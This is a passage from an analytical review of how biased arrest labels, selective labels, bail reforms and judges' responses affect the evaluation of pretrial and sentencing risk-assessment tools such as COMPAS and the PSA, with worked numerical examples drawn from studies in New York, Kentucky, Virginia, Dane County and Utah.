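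For drug crime, the bias appears to go in the opposite direction. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites figures showing that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. It also cites a meta-analysis which found that officers are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. This is compatible with the results on violence, because the meta-analysis concerns officers' decisions about suspects, while the FBI data also include incidents in which police never find the offender. ProPublica's outcome is any new arrest, which includes arrests for both drug offences and assaults, so no single correction for race could fix it.

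Using convictions instead of arrests would remove some wrongful arrests from the data. The data would still omit offences that police missed, and would reflect the choices of prosecutors and courts as well as those of the police. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point to evidence that convictions may be racially biased too. Violent rearrests are also relatively rare, so developers have fewer cases to train a model on.

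### Missed court dates and flight

Courts may detain people to prevent flight, or absconding from the legal process, but pretrial datasets record only failure to appear. In surveys that Bao and colleagues cite, people said they missed hearings because of work conflicts, scheduling problems and difficulty with transport. These problems are related to race and class, so a model that treats every missed hearing as flight makes more errors about some groups than others.

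A yes-or-no label also discards most of a person's attendance record. Someone who attends nine hearings and misses the tenth because a bus broke down receives the same label as someone who leaves the state after the first. Scheduling more hearings can make the same defendant look riskier. If a defendant has a 5% chance of missing any given hearing, independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one is about 10% with two hearings and 40% with ten. Knowing why someone missed a hearing would also help a court choose a response, such as childcare or a reminder.

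*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, argues that studies of failure to appear deserve more confidence than studies of rearrest, because the outcome is more likely to be accurate and does not depend on police resources or geography. The claim about accuracy is persuasive, since a court can see whether a defendant is present. But even an accurate record of attendance does not measure flight, and geography still has an effect if people miss hearings because they live far from a bus route. Some evaluations use the label for more than flight. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes failure to appear, alongside rearrest, as a proxy for new criminal activity.

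Missed court dates would be easier to improve as a label than rearrest. A court could record how many hearings a person attended, why they missed one and how soon they came back, whereas no agency could keep such a record of undetected crime. Defendants might not give the true reason for missing a hearing, but the court would know when they returned.

### Errors in race and criminal history

A fairness benchmark also needs an accurate record of each person's race. Bao and colleagues cite a study by Kristian Lum, Chesa Boudin and Megan Price (2020), which found that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they designated as Black. The COMPAS dataset treats Hispanic as a race and has no category for Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders.

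Errors in recording which group people belong to can hide part of a disparity. Suppose a tool flags 40% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size, and officers record a tenth of each group as members of the other. The recorded rates become 38% and 22%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16. Researchers have proposed corrections, but these depend on knowing how often the records are wrong.

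The study by Lum and colleagues also concerns booking charges, which officers enter when they bring someone to jail. Some risk instruments use these charges before anyone has reviewed them. The PSA counts whether the current offence is violent, so an officer who books a scuffle as an assault could raise the person's score, even if a prosecutor later drops the charge.

Past arrests have the same weakness as new ones. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, whom Bao and colleagues quote, recalls that when she was a public defender in New Orleans, three past arrests suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city, but suggested serious trouble for a white man. Criminologists have also found that people who offend very often tend to have a lower chance of arrest for each offence, so arrest counts understate their offending most.

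A model can appear more accurate than it is because policing affects both the past arrests it uses and the new arrests it predicts. Someone whom police stop often will tend to have more past arrests and a higher chance of a new one. Past arrests then predict new arrests well, even if they are a poor guide to the person's conduct.

### Faults in the COMPAS records

The COMPAS dataset has these general problems and some of its own. ProPublica collected arrests up to the end of March 2016, so only people scored by about 1 April 2014 could be followed for two full years. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein showed that ProPublica had removed people scored later from its two-year file if police had not rearrested them, but had kept 998 whom police had rearrested. Removing those 998 lowers the rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

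Correcting the mistake changes some results much more than others. The false positive rate stays at 32.3% because it depends only on people who were not rearrested, so ProPublica's finding that Black defendants had a higher false positive rate still holds. Overall accuracy changes by less than one percentage point, but the share of people with medium or high scores who were rearrested falls from 61% to 52%. A new model trained on the uncorrected file would also overestimate the rearrest rate.

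Bao and colleagues note the further problem that the two-year follow-up includes arrests made after a case has closed. If a case ends after four months, an arrest in the twentieth month still counts as a rearrest in the dataset, although the judge's pretrial decision covered only the first four months. Barenstein also found an unexplained drop in the number of people scored in June and July 2013, which was apparently present in the data the county supplied.

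Researchers can easily correct the cutoff, and if they had case closing dates, they could also shorten the follow-up. The corrected file would still record arrests rather than offences.

### Estimating what the records miss

Researchers can use surveys to estimate the missing offences. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) did this with arrest records from Harris County, Texas, in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. They sampled 10,000 people and calculated four risk scores for each, including the PSA's scores for new arrests and new violent arrests. On average, Black people scored higher than white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records, by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each instrument's range.

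Next they estimated how many offences had not led to arrest:

offences = arrests ÷ share of offences that lead to arrest

Zilka and colleagues took the share of offences that lead to arrest from national surveys, using people's own reports for drug offences and impaired driving, and victims' reports for violent and property crime. If a group has 100 arrests for an offence and 10% of such offences lead to arrest, the estimate is 1,000 offences, of which 900 are missing from the records. If 20% lead to arrest, the estimate is 500 offences, of which 400 are missing. They assigned the missing offences at random within each group, giving people with more past arrests a higher chance of receiving them. When they matched people on this estimated offending, the gap between Black and white people grew to between 4.5 and 11 points.

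The increase persisted across the assumptions they tried, which is good evidence that comparing people by arrests can hide a disparity. The size of the increase is less certain, because they applied national arrest shares to one county and, for the main result, assumed that people who already had an arrest record committed all the estimated offences. Their estimates for Hispanic people also changed considerably with the assumptions. The method cannot supply the labels a benchmark needs, because it estimates offending for groups, not individuals.

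Long-term studies can provide labels for individuals. In the study of 1,354 young people, researchers interviewed each participant repeatedly over seven years and compared their accounts with official records. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that adding self-reports makes measures of violence and crime more accurate. A benchmark built from such interviews would not depend on arrests, although some participants may conceal offences. This study would support conclusions only about young people with serious convictions, and a tool for adult defendants would need its own study.

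When such data are unavailable, researchers can use sensitivity analysis, which means repeating a calculation under different assumptions about the label bias. In the example of North and South, the recorded rearrest rates are 20% and 10%. If an offence is equally likely to lead to arrest in both places, North has twice as much offending. If arrest is 1.5 times as likely in North, it has a third more offending, and if arrest is twice as likely, the two places have equal rates of offending. A conclusion that holds across all plausible values is reasonably secure, but researchers have to decide which values are plausible, and there is little research to guide them. *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a review by Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), found that few studies had tried to measure how much biased arrest records distort risk scores.

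Models of label noise treat each recorded outcome as a possibly corrupted version of the true one and use estimated error rates to correct it. In the example, the correct adjustment doubles North's recorded rate and quadruples South's, giving 40% for both. If a researcher wrongly assumes that police arrest half of offenders everywhere, the adjusted rates are 40% for North and 20% for South, and the false difference remains. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that such methods depend on simplifying assumptions. Bao and colleagues cite work showing that if labels are wrong more often for one group, enforcing fairness on those labels can make predictions of the true outcomes both less accurate and less fair. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, calls adjustments that equalise predictions across racial groups superficial at best.

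Researchers can easily mistake another set of arrest records for the missing data on reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that accuracy on rearrest is the wrong way to measure the cost of fairness, and they acknowledge that no data on reoffending exist. Yet they test their adjusted models on a follow-up dataset that they say shows whether each person reoffended. They cite ProPublica as its source, and it has 6,216 observations, exactly as many as Barenstein's corrected file, so the test appears to use rearrests again.

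Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations for papers that now use COMPAS only to demonstrate an algorithm. A researcher who sets the offending and arrest rates knows the right answer for every case and can check whether a correction recovers it. The researcher would still need evidence that the simulated rates resemble a real county's before applying the result there.

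## How past decisions and policies shape the recorded outcomes

A court that recorded every offence and missed hearing correctly would still have no outcomes for the people its judges detained, which is known as the problem of selective labels. The behaviour of released people also depends partly on how the court treats them. A court that sends reminders will record fewer missed hearings than one that doesn't, even if the defendants are the same.

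### People who never had the chance to miss court

Statisticians describe the missing records in terms of potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each action a court could take. In the notation of *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, X is the recorded information about a person, D is the decision, and Y(d) is the outcome if the decision is d. In a pretrial case, Y(release) is 1 if the person would miss court after release and 0 if they would attend. The dataset contains this value only for people whom a judge released, so a benchmark can estimate

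P(Y(release) = 1 | X, D = release)

A judge with a new defendant needs something different:

P(Y(release) = 1 | X)

The two probabilities are equal if, among people with the same recorded information, those whom judges detain would have been as likely to miss court as those they release. This assumption, called unconfoundedness, fails when judges act on something the records omit, such as a remark in court about leaving the state.

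In the invented example below, a score gives 500 people a 10% chance of missing court (low) and another 500 a 40% chance (high).

| Score and decision | People | Would miss court if released | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, released | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| Low, detained | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| High, released | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| High, detained | 250 | 75 | 30% |

The score is exactly right for the 700 released people, but for the 300 detained people it is wrong about both groups and ranks them in the wrong order. This could happen if judges detain low-scoring people only after hearing something alarming, while many high-scoring people stay in jail because they can't afford bail. A researcher would see outcomes only for the released people and conclude that the score was perfectly calibrated.

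The county has the outcomes it needs to choose which of the people it already releases should get a reminder. But if it wants to release some of the people it now jails, it has no recorded outcomes for them.

### Comparing an algorithm with New York's judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gets around part of the problem using the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013 whose release a judge had to decide. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only flight risk, so the researchers trained their algorithm to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date. The paper calls this outcome "crime", so its headline reductions in crime for New York are reductions in missed court dates.

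The algorithm adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. Its AUC was 0.707 among released defendants in data kept aside for testing. An ordinary benchmark would report only this number, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it can't show whether the algorithm would improve decisions. That also depends on how well judges already decide, since even a weak algorithm would improve on releasing people at random, but a very accurate one would add nothing if judges already sorted defendants perfectly.

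Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and thought the harm of jail outweighed it. To separate these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, so judges in the same courthouse at the same time saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the release rate for the next fifth was 6.6 percentage points lower.

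Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know. They let the algorithm choose ten of them to detain, count the missed court dates among the remaining 80, and compare that count with the one for the stricter judge's 80. The method only removes people from a group that a judge released, so nobody has to guess what a detained person would have done.

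In the New York data, the second most lenient fifth of judges had a detention rate 6.6 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth, and 9.9% fewer missed court dates. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by raising the detention rate 2.8 points, or a 20.1% reduction by raising it 6.6 points. If the stricter judges had detained people in order of predicted risk, all their additional detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did.

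The comparison would be unfair if lenient judges were unusually good at noticing warning signs that the records omit, because their skill would then make the algorithm look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on people whom the most lenient judges had released. The model predicted outcomes about equally well for people released by stricter judges, which makes it unlikely that the lenient judges had such a skill.

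Showing that a court could detain fewer people is harder, because the algorithm must release some defendants whom judges detained. Kleinberg and colleagues assigned each of these defendants the failure rate of released people with the same recorded characteristics, which is called imputation. Using this method, they estimated that a court that released people in order of predicted risk could have 24.7% fewer missed court dates at the same release rate, or could reduce the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% with no increase in missed dates. In the table above, however, imputation would give the low-scoring detained people a failure rate of 10%, when their true rate is 60%.

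To test how much the results depended on imputation, the researchers made the much harsher assumption that everyone whom the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. The estimated reduction in missed dates shrank to 58.3% of its original size, leaving a reduction of about 14%. The reduction in jailing shrank to 44.2% of its original size, leaving about 19%. A still harsher assumption is possible, because this one treats people whom only the stricter judges detained as similar to released people with the same records. The evidence from random assignment supports that similarity but doesn't prove it.

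They also tested whether judges' private information was useful by training a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, with no information about who later missed court. Detaining people in the order this algorithm predicted judges would gave better results than the real judges' decisions, with about half the improvement that the risk algorithm achieved. Whatever judges were reacting to beyond the recorded facts seems, on average, to have made their decisions worse.

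### Aims that the algorithm does not score

A judge who appears to have made a mistake may have been pursuing a different goal, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. For instance, judges might have tolerated missed court dates to prevent violence, although the law allowed them to consider only flight risk. This explanation fits the data poorly, because at the same release rate, the algorithm trained on missed court dates would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%.

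Judges might also have wanted to avoid jailing a disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic people. These groups made up 88.9% of the people judges detained and 90.1% of those the algorithm would have detained. When the researchers required the algorithm to detain no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage. Limits on jail space also made little difference.

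Other aims are harder to rule out because the data contain nothing about jobs or families, so the researchers could not measure how often judges released people for the sake of their children or job. They chose bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow task there, and they warn against applying the same reasoning to sentencing, where deterrence, retribution and remorse also count. They also assume in their simulations that judges would follow every recommendation, but experience with tools in real courtrooms gives reason to doubt this.

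This kind of evaluation requires data on which judge heard each case, and where and when, as well as data on defendants and outcomes. The researchers also analysed 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties and estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates and rearrests by 18.8% at the same release rate. That dataset doesn't identify the judges, so the estimate depends on imputation without the check that random assignment provided in New York. A public benchmark that removes this information, even for good privacy reasons, has the same weakness.

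### Estimating the outcomes nobody observed

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, use differences between New York judges to estimate how many people in each racial group would commit pretrial misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) if the court released everyone. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly all defendants, so the misconduct rate among those released in each group would be close to that group's true average.

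No such judge exists, so Arnold and colleagues extend the trend from the most lenient judges in their data. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of a group see misconduct rates of 26%, 27.5% and 29% among those they release. A straight line through these points reaches 30.5% when everyone is released. The estimate depends on the shape of the line beyond the most lenient real judge, but Arnold and colleagues report that their main result holds for different shapes.

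With the average in hand, they can calculate how a judge treats people who would behave well:

release rate among those who would behave = (release rate × share of released people who behave) ÷ (1 − average misconduct risk)

For example, if a judge releases 80% of a group and 75% of those released avoid misconduct, then 60% of the whole group is released and avoids misconduct. If the group's average misconduct risk is 30%, then 70% of the group would avoid misconduct if released, and the judge releases 60 out of every 70 of these people, or 86%. Repeating the calculation for people who would commit misconduct, and for another group, shows whether the judge releases people with the same potential outcome at the same rate in both groups.

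In New York, judges' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 4.2 points of this gap, or 62%, remain when comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may produce differences in measured misconduct, but they hold policing fixed to isolate the judges' part in the gap. If heavier policing inflates the arrest risk of Black defendants, their method attributes to risk some of the gap that policing caused.

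The estimates can correct error rates for whole groups, but they don't provide the missing label for any individual. A benchmark could therefore use them to audit a judge or an algorithm for fairness across groups, though not to mark each prediction about a detained person as right or wrong.

Researchers know neither what a judge wants nor everything the judge knows. Kleinberg and colleagues handled this problem only case by case, and Rambachan (2024) takes it on in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024), which studies the same problem with New York judges, defines a systematic prediction mistake as a pattern of decisions that comes from misjudging the risk of groups of defendants rather than from the judge's own view of which cases need bail.

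Such a mistake can be visible even when some outcomes are missing. For example, suppose a judge releases people from one group, half of whom miss court, and detains people from another. Results from more lenient judges suggest that at most 30% of those detained would have missed court. If the judge cares equally about a missed date in either group, no consistent standard explains both choices. But if the judge has a reason to treat the groups differently, the same decisions may be sensible. Whether a researcher finds a mistake therefore depends on which characteristics the researcher allows the judge to care about.

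According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan found that at least 32% of New York City judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximisation. This means that no set of aims within the permitted range, combined with accurate predictions, could explain their decisions. The finding is more cautious than that of Kleinberg and colleagues. It supports the view that many judges misjudge risk, but does not establish how much better any particular algorithm would do.

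### Changing the form changes the result

All these methods treat the outcome of release as a hidden fact that better statistics could recover. Kleinberg and colleagues make this assumption explicit when they say that the effect of jail on flight is known, because a person in jail can't flee, and only the risk of flight needs predicting. The reasoning works if release means the same thing for everyone. But courts can change what happens between release and the hearing, and two field studies in New York City show that small changes have large effects.

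In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah studied summonses, the forms that police hand out for minor offences such as drinking in public or trespassing in a park. The form tells people to come to court 60 to 90 days later. About 40% did not, and a missed date led to an arrest warrant. The old form gave the date near the bottom, below details about the officer, and mentioned the warrant only on the back. The researchers worked with the city to put the date and place at the top and the warning about the warrant in bold on the front.

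Officers switched to the new form at different times in 2016, usually when they finished a pad of old ones. The researchers could therefore compare the last people each officer gave an old form with the first people the same officer gave a new one. The two groups had similar offences, similar records of missing court and the same predicted risk based on recorded characteristics, but the share who missed court fell from 47% with the old form to 40.8% with the new one. A model that was accurate for people with the old form would therefore have overestimated the risk for people with the new one by about six percentage points.

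The second study was a randomised trial with 23,243 people who had received the new form and provided a phone number. Some received no texts, and the others received three in the week before their court date. The texts reduced the share who missed court from 37.9% to 29.9%. The reduction was 6 percentage points for messages that helped people plan their trip to court, 8.9 points for messages that described the consequences of missing court, and 9.9 points for messages that did both. The researchers estimate that the form and the texts together avoided at least 30,000 warrants over three years.

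These people faced minor charges and no prospect of pretrial detention, so the texts might affect felony defendants differently. Only about 11% of people gave a phone number, and they were already somewhat more likely to attend. But the trial is strong evidence that many missed dates in this setting came from a lack of information rather than a decision to avoid court.

How this affects a benchmark depends on its metric. If texts reduced everyone's risk by the same proportion, the old predicted probabilities would be too high, but the ranking of defendants would stay the same. Even then, AUC could fall somewhat, because more people with high scores would now attend. If texts helped some people more than others, the ranking could also change. Fishbane and colleagues found suggestive evidence that their changes helped people in poorer neighbourhoods more, so a model that uses neighbourhood,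 or anything related to it, might rank people less accurately.

### Old estimates under new rules

John Koepke and David Robinson argued in 2018 that bail reform can make existing risk estimates obsolete. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes their argument that a tool that ignores recent reforms makes "zombie predictions", which overestimate risk because they are based on a system that no longer exists. A county might start sending reminders or offering services that prevent new arrests. It might also detain fewer people, which can reduce crime if people in jail lose the jobs and homes that helped them avoid it. A tool trained on older records would not account for the effects of these changes.

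New York has since changed the policy that produced Kleinberg's data. The Center for Court Innovation (2021) reports that the state's bail reform ended bail and pretrial detention in more than nine out of ten misdemeanour and non-violent felony cases and made supervised release available whatever the charge. Judges no longer decide whom to detain in most of those cases. The city's newer release tool also relies on earlier records. According to the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, its developers used more than 1.6 million arrests from 2009 to 2015 and found that one question in the previous tool, whether the defendant expected someone to come to the first hearing, predicted nothing.

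Reform can also make an old estimate of the overall failure rate too low. In the table of 1,000 defendants above, 145 of the 700 released people miss court, or 21%. If the court began to release everyone, the rate would rise to 25%, even if no individual became more likely to miss a hearing, because the newly released people are riskier on average. A county needs outcomes from after the reform to know which effect is larger.

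A model doesn't necessarily get worse just because its training data is older. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a version of their algorithm on cases from 2008 to 2012 and tested it on the first five months of 2013. Its advantage over the judges was at least as large as before. That test supports using a model for a while under much the same rules, but it can't show what would happen after a reform like New York's. Coston and colleagues make reliability over time a separate requirement because a tool that is valid today may stop being valid soon after a change in policy or population.

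### When predictions send out the patrols

Predictions can change police records. For example, suppose two districts, East and West, have the same amount of crime. A police department has ten patrols and, for historical reasons, sends six to East and four to West. Each patrol discovers five offences a week, so the records show 30 offences in East and 20 in West. If the department then assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime, it again sends six to East and four to West. The forecast that 60% of offences will occur in East matches the records every week, and the department never learns that the districts have the same amount of crime.

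Suppose a department has six patrols in East and four in West, and each week it moves one patrol to the district with more recorded crime. After four weeks all ten patrols are in East, and West appears to have no crime because no patrols are there to record it. This is a feedback loop, in which predictions influence the data that people later use to check them.

Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop. Suppose residents of each district also report 40 offences a week that patrols would not have found. The first week's records then show 70 offences in East and 60 in West, and a proportional rule would assign about 5.4 patrols to East. The next week it would assign about 5.1, moving closer to an equal split. Feedback is therefore more of a problem for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, than for burglaries that victims report. But if residents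 of one district trust the police less and report fewer crimes, their reports will not fully correct the error.

### The same defendants in two courts

A thought experiment shows how policy can change which model scores best on a benchmark. The same 1,000 defendants appear before two courts. Of these, 300 live far from the courthouse or have nobody to look after their children, 100 have gone into hiding during earlier cases, and 600 have none of these problems. The first court sends each defendant a letter with the court date. The second also offers transport and childcare.

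| Group | People | Miss court, letter only | Miss court, with transport and childcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport or childcare problem | 300 | 210 (70%) | 30 (10%) |
| Has gone into hiding before | 100 | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Neither | 600 | 30 (5%) | 30 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 320 (32%) | 140 (14%) |

One model predicts that everyone in the transport group will miss court and everyone else will attend. Another predicts that only the people who have hidden before will miss court. In the first court, the transport model is wrong about 200 people (20%) and the hiding model is wrong about 260 (26%). In the second court, the transport model's error is 38% and the hiding model's is 8%. The ranking of the models reverses even though the labels are accurate and complete in both courts.

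This example deliberately uses a large effect of help. Changes of the size that Fishbane and colleagues observed might alter the probabilities without altering which of two models ranks higher. A developer could reply that the model should include the court's services as inputs, which is a good answer if the training data include courts with and without those services. If every case came from the first court, the data contain no information about the effect childcare would have.

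The transport model is also a poor basis for decisions in the first court, even though it performed best there. It correctly identifies people who are likely to miss a hearing, but a judge might jail them when a bus ticket would have got them to court.

### A benchmark with a place and a date

Even if outcomes depend on policy, a benchmark can measure something definite if it states the policy. It could test how well a model predicts missed court dates among people whom one county released in a given year, under specified bail rules and with text reminders, instead of claiming to test the prediction of "flight risk". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* makes a similar point about medicine, where predicting heart disease means predicting it under a particular hospital's protocols and mix of patients.

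A county could use such a benchmark to check whether its own instrument still works, and could replace the test cases after each major reform. Selective labels would remain a problem if the county wanted to release people it had been detaining. A court that assigns cases to judges roughly at random could at least estimate how serious the problem is. Researchers who want to show that a method works everywhere would need results from many places and under many policies.

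### Predicting risk or predicting what helps

Knowing who is likely to miss court doesn't tell a court whom it can help. Suppose the first court in the thought experiment can afford transport and childcare for 100 people. If it chooses those with the highest risk, it will choose the 100 people who have gone into hiding before, and prevent no missed court dates. If it chooses 100 people from the transport group, it will prevent about 60. The best rule for reducing missed dates uses the expected effect of the help:

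effect(X) = P(Y(letter) = 1 | X) − P(Y(letter and help) = 1 | X)

The effect is 60 percentage points for the transport group and zero for everyone else. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* argues that evaluators should study decisions and their effects in this way, because a score used in an institution is part of a policy. Courts often use one prediction for several purposes. The same estimate of a person's risk of failing to appear may inform decisions about both detention and supervised release, even though that risk is little guide to whether supervision would reduce it.

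Mixing policies in the training data also makes risk estimates misleading. If half of the transport group received help in the past, their recorded failure rate would average 40%, which matches neither the 70% rate without help nor the 10% rate with it. A counterfactual risk model estimates a separate probability for each action the court could take. Its estimates would still hold if the county later gave help to everyone, provided the help and the people's circumstances stayed the same.

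That condition is hard to meet, because a single name can cover very different interventions. Supervised release means electronic monitoring in Cook County, while a pilot programme in Queens, New York, provided counsellors and social services. An estimate from Queens would therefore be of little use in Cook County. Close monitoring can even worsen the recorded outcome, because it gives people more conditions to violate.

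A court may also have good reasons to help the people at highest risk even when others would benefit more, for example, if it thinks that those in greatest need have the strongest claim. Calculating the effects shows how many more hearings people would miss as a result, but it doesn't settle whom the court should help.

Estimating effects also involves missing outcomes, because each person either receives help or doesn't, and nobody observes both results. Random assignment solves this problem for average effects. In the New York text trial, chance determined who received messages, so researchers could use the data to test any proposed rule for sending them. They would select the people whose assignment matched the rule's choice, adjust for the odds of each assignment, and calculate how many missed court. They could then compare two rules on the same data and metric, as an ordinary benchmark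 compares two models, without knowing the right answer for any individual.

The result would apply to people with minor summonses who gave the police a phone number, so a court that wanted to text felony defendants would need a new randomised trial. Courts can easily randomise text messages but can hardly randomise who goes to jail, so researchers studying detention would still depend on accidental differences between judges and on the assumptions that Kleinberg, Arnold and their colleagues had to make.

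## What judges and lawyers do with a score

Bao and colleagues' third premise is that a tool's effect depends on the officials who receive its scores. Field studies can test this because they record what judges, lawyers and social workers did after receiving an algorithm's output. *Man and machine* distinguishes three questions: whether an instrument predicts its outcome, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide differently when they have it. A systematic review cited there put the AUC of six pretrial instruments between 0.64 and 0.73, which is well above chance. Yet the tools seem to have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

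### From a score to a recommendation

Judges usually receive a recommendation along with a score, and each jurisdiction that uses the PSA writes its own rule for that recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule in Dane County, Wisconsin. If both six-point scores are 4 or lower and there is no violence flag, the recommendation is a signature bond, a written promise to return that requires no payment. If either score is 6 or there is a violence flag, it is a cash bond of $1,000 or more. In all other cases, it is a smaller cash bond.

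Virginia set its cutoff differently. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the legislature asked for a tool to identify the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders so that courts could divert them from prison or jail. Under such a rule, whether someone counts as low risk depends on how they compare with other offenders, whatever their actual chance of reoffending.

Across jurisdictions, "high risk" has meant a predicted chance of rearrest from 10% to 42%. A defendant with a 15% chance could be called high risk in one county but not in another. The instrument's AUC would be the same under either cutoff.

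Recommendations also affect judges' decisions independently of the predictions behind them. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, judges' bail decisions changed when some recommendations changed, even though the predictions stayed the same. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* reported that in Cook County, more than 97% of defendants in the lowest risk category were released, while more than half of "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended. Reform advocates think judges overestimate the danger these defendants pose. That is plausible if judges don't know what probability the label stands for, but high-risk defendants may also be detained because they face more serious charges.

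### Kentucky's default and Virginia's sentences

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Under the law, judges were to release defendants with low or moderate risk immediately and without money bail, though judges could override this default. A brief by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compares release rates before and after the reform.

If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Some judges released more than 70% of them this way, and others released almost none. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes in the same years, but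 those other changes would have to be very large to hide a 37-point rise.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites a study which found that judges in Kentucky rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and that this widened the racial gap in pretrial release.

Kentucky switched to the PSA in July 2013. A year later the Arnold Foundation, which had paid for the tool's development, announced in *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) that crime by released defendants had fallen by almost 15% while more people were being released. Stevenson's 2018 study traced the apparent fall to unfinished cases. Suppose police rearrest 10% of defendants before their cases end, but a fifth of those arrests happen after the researchers collect their data. The recorded rate is then 8%, which looks like a 20% fall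 in crime even if nothing has changed.

Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences and, separately, for sex offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

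To reach this result, Stevenson and Doleac (2019, working paper) first compared nonviolent offenders whose scores fell just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were very similar, but the tool recommended diversion only for those below the cutoff. People in that group were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore affected sentencing, although judges diverted fewer than half of all the people for whom the tool recommended it.

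Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing changes over time among people eligible for the assessment with changes among people who were not. If incarceration fell by five points in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero. The estimate for nonviolent offenders was very close to zero because judges had become more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones. In theory, this shift should have reduced reoffending, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less as the years passed.

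Age is part of the explanation. Young people have higher risk scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool was introduced, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier researchers, including Kleinberg and colleagues in their simulation, may have mistaken some of this deliberate leniency for prediction errors.

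The researchers also considered whether incarceration made people more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled out the benefit. In their data, however, incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Another possibility is that the instrument gave judges little new information. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, though it could still sort many defendants by risk.

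Statewide, the researchers found no change in racial disparities, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. But disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

For sex offenders, the policy had the opposite of its intended effect. The score could only authorise longer sentences, and people just above the cutoff did receive sentences 34% longer than those just below it. Overall, however, sex offenders received shorter sentences and fewer were incarcerated. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, because judges could point to it if the person reoffended. This explanation fits what judges said in interviews, but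 the researchers did not test it directly.

Unlike a randomised trial, these estimates depend on the assumption that eligible and ineligible offenders would have followed the same trend without the tool.

### Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of how a modern risk score affects judges' decisions. In Dane County, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The 2020 analysis covers 1,890 people arrested during the first year of the trial, with two years of follow-up.

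*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 9,855 people in four Utah counties. Whether the judge received the PSA was again random. The table shows the results of both trials, and some percentages are calculated from the published counts and rates. New criminal activity means a new arrest. In Utah, it also includes a citation for an offence that can lead to jail.

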